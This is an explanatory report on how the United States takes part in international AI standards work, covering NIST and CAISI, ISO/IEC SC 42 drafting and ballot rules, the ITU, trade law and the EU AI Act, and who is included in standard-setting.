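# How the United States Works with Other Countries on AI Standards and the Responsibilities of Frontier Developers

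## What AI standards are and who acts for the United States

AI standards are agreed ways of describing, testing and managing artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and professional bodies negotiate them across borders because developers sell the same models almost everywhere. The United States has an unusual role because most of the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Any other government that wants to influence how those models behave must deal with the companies or the US government, whether through standards committees, joint testing, bilateral agreements or summits. People in these settings often mean quite different things by "standards".

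In the strict sense, a technical standard is a published document that sets agreed terms, requirements or test methods. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A voluntary consensus standard is written by a body that is open to interested parties and works by general agreement, which means it must respond to objections but may overrule them. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires U.S. federal agencies to prefer such standards to their own wherever practical, which helps explain why officials in Washington tend to turn to industry committees before regulation.

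Conformity assessment is the checking, by the maker or an outsider, that a product or organisation meets a standard. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), drew a comparison with cars, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests with dummies. The agency also publishes the data and sets national standards. AI has no counterpart to this system. Government scientists do test some models, so the Federation of American Scientists overstated slightly in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) when it complained that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors that companies pick. The scientists need the developer's cooperation if the company keeps the model on its own servers, but they can download an open-weight model, as anyone can, and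 test it without asking.

Those tests are evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a leading developer is a company that builds frontier models. The models and companies these terms cover change as the technology advances, so a frontier model this year may not be one next year.

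### Four things that go by one name

A government could not use existing technical documents to determine whether a new model would help someone break into a hospital's computers. For example, ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on AI risk management from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes a process in which a developer lists misuse among its risks, judges how likely and how bad the harm would be, decides what to do and keeps a record. Two companies could both follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a table matching a late draft of that document to its own AI Risk Management Framework, which is similarly general, voluntary guidance.

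A test method examines the model itself. Testers might build a sealed copy of a hospital network, give the model some hacking tools and a time limit, and count the machines it takes over. Somebody must then decide which score is alarming. For cyberattacks, the American government has given that decision to an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This label is narrower than "frontier model" because it depends on cyber capability alone. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also prevents outside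 scientists from checking whether the test is any good. NIST has a more open programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme grades models in selected areas on exclusive data.

Political principles are vaguer, usually on purpose. The OECD Recommendation on AI, which the United States endorsed in 2019, calls for AI systems that are robust, secure and safe throughout their life. Its signatories all agree that a model should not help to attack hospitals, but they don't have to test whether one would. Officials do not always distinguish principles from technical documents. Alexandra Seymour, of the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, spoke of diplomacy to promote "American AI cybersecurity standards and norms", according to CyberScoop's *US wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards* (2026).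 That phrase could cover a test protocol or a paragraph in a communiqué.

Company promises are another category. A developer can announce that once its models can carry out certain attacks unaided, it will not release them until safeguards are in place. The company chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord, also belongs in this category, even though President Trump signed it along with six companies on 29 September 2026.

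A company's in-house test can eventually become law. Other laboratories may copy it, a committee may write the method up as a technical standard, and a legislature may then make the standard compulsory. An argument over the wording of a test can therefore be an early argument over law. The US government also uses "standard" to mean the product that most people end up using, which no committee votes on. It claims on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that "whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards" ("SI", for super intelligence, has been the administration's term for AI since September 2026).

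### Who acts for the United States

No single office represents the United States on AI standards. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, comes closest. It coordinates the federal government's work on AI standards, helps write them, and chairs the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy, where agencies try to agree on their positions. NIST is not a regulator, and a company can ignore its framework without breaking the law.

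The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the government's main point of contact for AI companies that want testing or joint research. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Much of the expertise it needs is elsewhere in government, so it chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to draw on it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as of November 2024: the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The June 2026 order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity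 and Infrastructure Security Agency in the lead on cyber capability, rather than CAISI, and gave NIST's director a consulting role.

The Department of State negotiates declarations and agreements, and it leads American delegations to intergovernmental bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and steers policy across agencies, but it cannot regulate companies. In October 2026, Trump announced another body to coordinate federal AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force, under four officials: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. They report directly to Trump and the chief of staff, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence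 Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). None of the four is from NIST or the Department of State.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), rather than any of these offices, represents the United States in ISO and IEC, where each country has one national body. ANSI is a private non-profit organisation whose members include companies, trade associations and government agencies. It also keeps its members informed about rivals' plans. For example, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) offers them an English translation of the Chinese government's plan and highlights the parts on standards.

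Congress controls the money and could turn any of this into law, but it has mostly not done so for frontier models. That leaves the companies with a good deal of power. They own the models, employ many of the people who know how to test them, and send experts to the committees. Under the voluntary framework provided for in the June 2026 order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, but it can also decline. Under the same order, the section on this framework cannot be read as authority for compulsory licensing.

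### From safety institute to standards centre

American policy has changed direction once in this period, quite sharply, while much of the machinery stayed where it was.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. It also told NIST to write a plan for "global engagement" on AI standards, among other tasks, and NIST published a draft of the plan the following April. The Department of Commerce announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST days after Biden signed the order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* recounts. The revocation ended the reporting requirement. That same month Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, on removing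 barriers to American leadership in AI.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) interpreted the removal of "safety" from the name as a sign of a real shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

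He is right about the priorities, I should think most readers of Lutnick's statement would agree, but the work changed less than the rhetoric.

CAISI still evaluates cyber, biological and chemical dangers, maintains the voluntary agreements with developers, and chairs TRAINS. The emphasis on competition is clearer in its mandate, which includes assessing "adversary" AI systems for back doors and covert foreign influence, and tracking how widely other countries adopt those systems.

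On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records. The order kept the existing legal definition for now. CAISI, renamed for the second time, is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its web page still lists work under the older abbreviation.

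### The Action Plan's international chapter

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, which still sets the direction abroad, on 23 July 2025, between the two renamings. The plan has three parts, covering innovation, infrastructure, and "international AI diplomacy and security". The international part is the smallest, and Davis Polk's *America's AI Action Plan Pillar 3* (2025) counted about 16 of the plan's 100-odd actions in it. That part's seven headings cover exports of American AI to allies, Chinese influence in international governance bodies, enforcement of export controls on computing power, loopholes in the controls on chip-making equipment, the alignment of allies' protection measures with American ones, government evaluation of national security risks in frontier models, and biosecurity.

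Standards come under the heading on China. That section criticises Chinese influence in international bodies, as well as the "burdensome regulations" those bodies produce and their vague codes of conduct, which it says promote cultural agendas at odds with American values. It calls on the Departments of Commerce and State to use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for approaches that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* suggested that the regulations bother the administration more than Chinese influence does. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed the intention to counter China in these bodies but found the tone towards partners somewhat antagonistic, because it treats allies mostly as customers or as obstacles to compliance.

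That criticism seems to be a fair reading of the text. But the plan commits the United States to working inside the standards bodies, when an administration that thinks so little of them might have left.

The domestic part of the plan matters abroad because other countries use NIST's documents. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), AGORA's plain-text copy, instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. It also directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and asks it to bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they have learned about evaluations.

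### Two duties in one office

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties for CAISI, in nearly the same words the U.S. Department of Commerce used to announce them in 2025. Two of them are an odd combination. CAISI is to work with NIST staff to "assist industry to develop voluntary standards", but also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

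One sensible reading is that voluntary standards are a means to lighter foreign regulation. If a good common test exists, a foreign ministry has less reason to invent its own, and a developer can face one test instead of twenty. Many professional standards writers would say that this is the whole point of standards.

CAISI's roles as a developer of standards and a guard against burdensome foreign regulation can conflict when another country makes a standard mandatory. Suppose CAISI helps to write a sound test for cyberattack capability, and another country makes passing it a condition of sale. CAISI would have succeeded in developing a standard, but it might have to object to the use of its own test. The mandate does not define "burdensome", so whether CAISI objected would depend on whoever directs the centre at the time.

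A test result is useful to another government only if that government believes the testers would have reported the same score for anyone's model. CAISI assesses Chinese systems, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Its measurements may be accurate, but a foreign official can still point out that it has a mandate for American dominance. CAISI could reply by publishing its methods and results, but ABC News reported that by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will bias the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

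CAISI gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It also has no statute of its own, which is partly why a commerce secretary could remake it by announcement. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would establish the centre in law, rename it again (as the Center for AI Security and Innovation) and authorise $20 million a year through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needs to do its job.

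## How the United States takes part in international standards bodies

The best-known technical standards on AI come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. JTC 1 is the committee on information technology that ISO and IEC run jointly, and SC 42 is its subcommittee on AI. At a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). According to ISO, Diab's term now runs to the end of 2027. ANSI, the American national body, provides the secretariat.

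Countries join SC 42 as participating members, which are expected to vote, or as observers. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members, 16 observers and six published standards, and the committee has since published dozens more standards. An American chairs the committee's meetings and an American institute circulates its papers, but the United States has one vote, like every other participating member.

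### ISO/IEC 42001 from proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks through which an organisation controls the AI it develops, sells or uses. *New International Standard for AI Management Systems Published* (2024), from Japan's economy ministry (METI), explains that ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already follows either will find the layout familiar. The standard applies equally to a laboratory that trains a chatbot and a hospital that buys one. Like the risk guidance in ISO/IEC 23894, it concerns the organisation more than the model.

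The work began in Tokyo in October 2019, when SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea. In April 2020 the committee approved a justification study, an extra step that ISO requires before work starts on a new management system standard. An ordinary proposal goes straight to a ballot, which lasts 12 weeks by default. Under the current Directives, the rulebook for ISO and IEC committees (ISO/IEC, 2026), a proposal needs the support of two thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the supporters must also promise to provide experts. A country that votes no must give a reason for its vote to count.

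The five-country rule could be hard to meet for standards on frontier models, because few countries have people who have trained one. Under the Directives, a committee may ask for an exemption if it can document that the knowledge exists in only a very small number of member countries.

SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020 and gave the work to its first working group. National bodies nominate the experts in a working group, but the experts speak for themselves and revise a working draft until they agree on it. They decide much of a standard's content at this stage, so a company that can spare an engineer for three years has a large advantage over one that sends in comments at the end.

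Member countries then have at least eight weeks to comment on the next version, the committee draft, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leadership decides whether opposition counts as sustained, but opponents can appeal.

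All the national bodies in ISO and IEC then receive an enquiry draft and have 12 weeks to vote on it. Many consult the public first. The AI Standards Hub, a British website, posted a "last call" for comments on the draft of ISO/IEC 42001, with a deadline just after New Year 2023. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), came out on 22 September 2023. National bodies have six weeks to vote on a final draft, and no technical changes are allowed at that stage. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023, just over four years after the Tokyo meeting and 38 months after SC 42 approved the project.

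### The two tests in a ballot

The enquiry draft and the final draft each pass if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The secretariat does not count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments.

Suppose that 30 participating members return a ballot and nobody else votes. Twenty vote in favour, seven vote against and three abstain, which leaves 27 votes to count. The draft passes the first test, which requires at least two-thirds in favour, with 74 per cent. It fails the second, which allows no more than a quarter against, because seven is 25.9 per cent of 27. The draft would pass if one member switched from against to in favour, from against to abstaining, or from abstaining to in favour.

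| Ballot | For | Against | Abstaining | Share in favour | Share against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first cast | 20 | 7 | 3 | 74.1% | 25.9% | Fails |
| One opponent votes in favour | 21 | 6 | 3 | 77.8% | 22.2% | Passes |
| One opponent abstains | 20 | 6 | 4 | 76.9% | 23.1% | Passes |
| One abstainer votes in favour | 21 | 7 | 2 | 75.0% | 25.0% | Passes |

The draft in the last row passes because exactly a quarter is allowed. A yes vote from an observer country would have the same effect, because the second test counts the votes of all national bodies. A delegation can therefore try to save a draft without winning over its firmest opponent, by approaching a country with no strong view or by offering a hesitant opponent a change of wording in return for an abstention.

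If an enquiry draft fails, the chair can send out a revised version for another eight weeks of voting, return the text to the committee for comments, or downgrade it to a Technical Specification, a lesser kind of document described below.

### How one American vote takes shape

The 1995 technology transfer act directs federal agencies to participate in voluntary standards bodies and to prefer their standards, when doing so serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission. Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, contains the detailed instructions. An agency that writes its own standard when a suitable voluntary one exists must report its reasons. Under the circular, officials who sit on a committee participate on equal terms with the other members and should not dominate it.

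ANSI casts the American vote in SC 42, but it relies on the AI committee of INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, to decide what the vote should be. INCITS operates under the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies. The AI committee receives the same drafts as SC 42, nominates American experts and prepares American comments. Companies, federal agencies and other organisations pay fees to belong to it.

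A draft standard might require developers to keep detailed records of serious failures. A cloud company might object that the records would expose its customers' secrets, an auditing firm might want more detail, and a NIST scientist might care mostly about whether two companies would count failures in the same way. They would debate the draft, agree on comments and vote. If NIST is outvoted, it cannot send a second American vote to Geneva. However, NIST says that a working group on AI standards, under the interagency committee it chairs, helps coordinate government and private positions.

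This arrangement brings in people who know how the products work. It also means that the American position reflects the views of the organisations that joined and took part. If a frontier developer stays out, older firms with large standards departments could set the position, and their interests may be different.

ANSI's second role, as secretariat, is supposed to be neutral. ANSI is also the secretariat of the parent committee, according to the cover sheet of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). The secretariat compiles comments and, with the chair, proposes whether a draft should advance, which gives it some influence over timing. But if two participating members disagree with a proposal to advance a committee draft, the draft has to go to a meeting. The role is probably more useful for the early knowledge and personal contacts it brings than for any power to push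 a draft through.

### The ITU, where governments vote

Governments are the voting members of the International Telecommunication Union. Companies can join its technical sectors but cannot vote at the plenipotentiary conference, which sets the organisation's mandate every four years. An American company that wants something from the conference must first persuade the Department of State.

The United States helped put AI on the ITU's agenda. *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), submitted by Canada and the United States, proposed a resolution on AI to that year's ITU conference in Bucharest. Governments merged it with a European text to produce Resolution 214, which they kept narrow. The resolution directed the ITU to continue its AI work on telecommunications "within its mandate and core competencies", according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways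 from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*.

By 2026 the ITU's work had broadened. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, which the secretary-general submitted to the ITU's Council, groups this work under solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy, and mentions a request for more money. The Trump administration wanted the ITU to do less of this work. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) included an amendment to Resolution 214, which the ITU posted on 25 October, 15 days before the next conference opened in Doha. According to Anthony Rutkowski's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, published by CircleID, the amendment would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleted references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics.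 Rutkowski counted five other proposals on the resolution, including a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam, and considered all five modest.

The conference ended on 27 November 2026. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that governments agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* adds that 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's binding record. The ITU has restricted the provisional text to authorised users, so the public cannot yet see what happened to the American amendment.

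The published priorities refer to "AI", which suggests that the new American vocabulary did not catch on. They focus on security, interoperability, standards and skills and don't mention ethics or regulation, so the United States may have got some of the restraint it wanted. Both inferences are guesses, though, because a summary can leave out a lot and the resolution itself could contradict them.

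### How voluntary texts acquire force

Trade rules give governments a reason to use international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base product regulations on the relevant international standard, if one exists, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. If a regulation pursues such an aim and follows the standard, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although they can try to prove otherwise.

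If a country requires every maker of AI-equipped medical scanners to run a management system, and adopts ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard, an American exporter will find the requirement hard to challenge under WTO rules. If the country invents its own system instead, American diplomats can ask why the international one would not do. However, the WTO agreement on such requirements covers goods. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet is probably supplying a service, which falls under a different agreement with looser obligations. WTO rules may therefore constrain how countries regulate scanners more than how they regulate frontier models.

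The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. The American government has long argued that bodies should be judged by their procedures, so an open, consensus-based organisation such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers can qualify even though its members are companies and individuals rather than countries. The European Union gives more weight to ISO, IEC and the ITU. Each side prefers the arrangement that suits it, since American firms are strong in the private bodies and Europe has many national votes in the other three.

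The EU's AI Act links standards to law more directly. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows one, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company may comply another way, but it must then show that it meets those requirements. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have given the job of writing these standards to a joint committee, JTC 21, which had more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

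American experts can influence European texts through SC 42, because an agreement lets ISO and CEN develop standards together or adopt each other's. SC 42 appointed a representative to JTC 21 in October 2021, and a year later set up a group to look for projects the two committees could share. ISO/IEC 42001 has since become a European standard, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) records its publication in Slovenia in May of that year.

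ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act. JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, has been drafting a separate quality management standard for the Act. That standard is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 gives an organisation much more freedom to start from its own objectives. An American company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will probably need to do more work before it can rely on the presumption of conformity in Europe.

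### NIST's zero drafts and the agent initiative

One way the US government tries to gain influence over standards is by writing the first draft. In 2025 NIST began a pilot project on "zero drafts", texts that it prepares before any standards committee has taken up the subject. NIST invites ideas from anyone, including people who would never join INCITS, and posts an outline for comment. It then writes a draft and offers it to a standards body, which can rewrite or reject it. Early subjects included the documentation of datasets and models, and methods for testing AI systems.

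A committee that starts from a decent draft can avoid months of argument about scope and headings. The country that supplies the draft also gets to define the problem, which is presumably part of the appeal for the US government. Foreign experts may be wary for the same reason, and the text still needs two thirds of the votes. So far the project has produced outlines and drafts but no finished international standards. If a committee approved work on a standard based on one of these drafts in January 2026 and took as long as ISO/IEC 42001 did, the standard would appear in March 2029.

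CAISI announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to support secure and interoperable agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software, often with little supervision. For example, an agent that books a flight may need to prove to the airline's computers whom it is acting for and how much it may spend, and the airline needs some assurance that a malicious web page has not hijacked the agent. Digital Policy Alert lists the initiative as "under deliberation" and shows the launch as the only event in its timeline.

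The choice of subject is sensible because companies want agents to work with one another's products, which gives them a commercial reason to agree. That reason is often missing when the subject is catastrophic risk. But such an initiative depends on published drafts and staff who can attend meetings for years, so CAISI's recent halt in publishing is a poor sign.

### Whether China is overtaking the United States

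American warnings about Chinese influence in standards bodies, including those in the Action Plan, often treat it as a single, rising quantity. In SC 42, a few indicators of influence can be counted, because ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists the committee's officers as of November 2024, its former officers, and the editors it reappointed in October 2020 to lead the drafting of particular documents.

| Country | Officer posts, November 2024 | Former officer posts | Documents by editor's country, October 2020 |
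|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Japan | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ireland | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Germany | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Others | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 17 | 11 |

In 2024, Americans held three of the 17 posts, including the chair, and China held one, the leadership of the working group on computational approaches. China had a larger share of the former posts, but some of those were in study groups that have since closed, so the fall from five to one exaggerates any decline. Still, these figures do not support the idea that China has taken over the committee.

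Europeans edited eight of the 11 documents, and Americans edited none. The list is old and leaves out projects that SC 42 approved at the same meeting, but it suggests that people who worry about who drafts the standards should also consider Europe. European countries also have enough votes to block a draft. If all 31 participating members in 2020 had voted, and no one else had, eight negative votes would have been enough, and more than eight of the members were European. Neither China nor the United States could have blocked a draft without allies.

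The American position in the ITU looks strong, at least at the top. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won a second term as secretary-general in Doha with 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. She had no opponent. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the other four elected leaders come from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia. China and the United States both won seats on the Council, which controls the budget, and on the board that interprets the radio regulations. Alexander, a former American official who worked on internet governance, concludes that the United States has prevailed overall in the long dispute over how far governments should control the internet.

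However, election results are a poor measure of who writes the technical texts. A Chinese company can send 20 engineers to an ITU study group without holding any office, and neither the officer lists nor the Doha results would show it. Counting a country's proposals can overstate its influence, because it can submit many that nobody adopts. The available figures are enough to reject a general claim that China has overtaken the United States, but not to rule out a Chinese lead in particular subjects.

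The United States can also lose influence for reasons that have little to do with China. In 2022 it proposed the ITU's resolution on AI, but in 2026 it tried to forbid much of the work that other governments wanted to do under that resolution. The ITU's American secretary-general can do little about this because she works for all the members.

### Whether consensus is too slow for frontier models

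SC 42 approved the ISO/IEC 42001 project in October 2020, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3. By the time the standard came out, OpenAI had also released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Critics of consensus standards argue that a test written at that pace would be designed for models that nobody uses any more. I think they are mostly right about detailed tests of dangerous capabilities.

At the current minimum periods, comments on the committee draft and the two later ballots take 26 weeks, only about a sixth of the 38 months that ISO/IEC 42001 needed. Most of the rest went on writing, answering comments and editing, which a good first draft could shorten. AI tools may also help. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) describes new guidance on how committees may use them in their work.

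Committees can also shorten the process. They may skip the committee draft if the experts already agree, and they can go straight to publication after a successful enquiry vote if the text needs no technical changes. When the market needs something sooner, a working group's final draft can become a Technical Specification or a Publicly Available Specification, both of which have less standing than a full international standard. Fewer countries have examined these specifications, so they represent weaker agreement. A regulator may hesitate to base a law on one, and an exporter gains less from following it.

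Some defenders of the process answer that speed is the wrong aim where the science is unsettled. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) warned that a standard which gets ahead of the science may be "technically incoherent". This is a good argument against writing a poor test into law. It is little help to an official who has to decide this month whether a model is too dangerous to release, and who will use some test whether or not a committee has approved it.

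Governments have filled part of the gap by agreeing on testing practices directly with each other. American agencies have also published guides on AI security for an international audience, including two that CyberScoop dates to May and December 2025. Such guides can appear in months because they don't require the agreement of 30 countries, but other countries are freer to ignore them for the same reason.

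Dividing the work between standards committees and a smaller group of specialists seems more promising than having committees race to keep up with AI. A management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 stays relevant for a long time, since a company will need someone responsible for risk whatever its models can do. A committee could also standardise how testers report an evaluation, including which version of the model they used, what tools it had, how many attempts they allowed and how they counted a success. The specialists could then set out the hacking tasks and the score that should cause alarm in a separate document, which they would revise every few months. Countries would still have to agree on who belongs to that group, and the United States, which has most of the leading developers and its own classified benchmark, might not want to share the job.

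## Who is included in making AI standards

If a small group of specialists wrote tests for frontier models, most countries would have nobody in it, and many have nobody in the larger committees either. Official documents on AI standards often contain promises to be "inclusive". This can mean inclusion in the process, where people can propose a standard, comment on drafts and vote, or inclusion in the content, where the finished standard suits their languages, local risks and compliance budgets.

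A country can help write a standard that doesn't meet its needs, or get one that does without taking part. Suppose a committee is writing a test for chatbots that give medical advice. A delegate from a country where most patients speak Swahili could attend every meeting and still lose the vote on adding Swahili questions. A committee of rich countries with no African members could add those questions and a section on malaria. The second committee's test would serve patients better at first, but without members from the region, the committee might not notice when the test needed updating.

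Compliance costs are easy to overlook because a standard has the same requirements for everyone. If an audit costs $20,000, a company with annual sales of $200 million spends 0.01 percent of its sales on it, while a start-up with annual sales of $200,000 spends 10 percent.

### What keeps people out

At the end of 2020, about three quarters of the world's countries did not take part in SC 42, even as observers. High-income countries held at least 11 of its 17 officer posts in November 2024. Experts from these countries also edited at least nine of the 11 documents for which the committee reappointed editors in 2020.

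No rule keeps poorer countries out of international standards work. NIST's plan for global engagement lists six principles that traditionally govern this work, including a commitment to participation by low- and middle-income countries. The obstacles are practical, and the plan doesn't estimate their cost. National bodies pay dues to ISO and IEC, and American organisations also pay to join the committee that decides the American vote. Delegates have to travel too, and although video calls have eased that burden, they are a poor substitute for the conversations in which delegates bargain over wording.

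Staff time is probably a bigger problem than airfares. SC 42 had 33 projects under way in June 2024. If each took 38 months, as ISO/IEC 42001 did, and went through a committee draft, an enquiry draft and a final draft, members would receive a new draft about every 12 days. Some of the 33 were technical reports, which need fewer rounds, so the real load was lighter, but it would still overwhelm a standards office with one official for all of information technology.

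Expertise is also scarce, especially on frontier models, but committees can define it too narrowly. For example, a nurse who has seen a chatbot misread symptoms described in her language knows about a failure that the engineers who trained it may have missed.

ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards, so small firms may have to buy a document to find out whether it applies to them. This is particularly awkward in Europe, where, as NIST points out, a 2016 European Court of Justice ruling made harmonised standards part of EU law.

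The choice of organisation also affects who can take part in making standards. Nearly every government belongs to the ITU and can vote at its main conference without employing a team of AI engineers. The United States prefers industry-led committees and tried to narrow the ITU's work on AI in 2026. It has respectable technical reasons, but this favours committees where poorer countries have few people over the ITU, where they have many votes. Americans have a similar but milder complaint about Europe. NIST says CEN and CENELEC are sometimes limited in their openness to American participants.

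### NIST's plan for global engagement

NIST published the plan in July 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI. Anyone could comment on the draft, and NIST received 57 comments. Commenters included Business Roundtable, the Consumer Technology Association and Control AI, a campaign group based in London. A ministry in Zambia could also have commented, but it would have had to find the request on a US agency's website and respond in English within about five weeks.

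The plan sorts possible topics for standards into three groups. NIST considered how widely people recognised the need, how much global involvement would help, how urgent the work was and whether the science was ready.

| NIST's judgement | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Terminology; testing and measurement; the origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; sharing information about systems and data; training data; responses to incidents |
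| Needed, but more science or earlier standards must come first | Energy and other resource use; conformity assessment; shared test datasets |
| Needed, but basic research must come first | Explaining a model's outputs; dividing work between people and AI; comparing AI hardware |

Even in the first group, NIST thought that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and methods for evaluating effects on people in realistic settings might need more study. A health ministry would need those methods to find out whether a system that works in California also works in a rural clinic in Tanzania. Only three of SC 42's 28 published projects and four of its 33 in progress focused on measurement, and none covered the effects of deployed systems on society.

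This gap also hurts small firms. The plan favours performance-based standards, which specify a result and let each organisation decide how to reach it, so one careful engineer might be enough to comply. But a committee cannot specify a result that nobody knows how to measure, so it will tend to ask for procedures and records instead, which large companies already have departments to produce.

To bring in more people from abroad, NIST recommended translating important documents, paying for training, and finding ways to give users in developing countries access to standards that cost money. It also proposed a "roadshow" at AI conferences, where many researchers know little about standards, and a worldwide network of experts with strong representation from poorer countries. The plan assigned the Department of State, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and two trade agencies to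 use foreign aid to train and support participants from partner countries. It also suggested handbooks and workshops for small firms, academics and civil society in the United States.

These are sensible measures against most of the obstacles, but none came with a budget or a target number of participants. NIST was supposed to report to the president within 180 days on what agencies had done. That deadline fell around 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump revoked the order behind the plan. Later that year, his administration shut down most of USAID and moved the rest into the Department of State.

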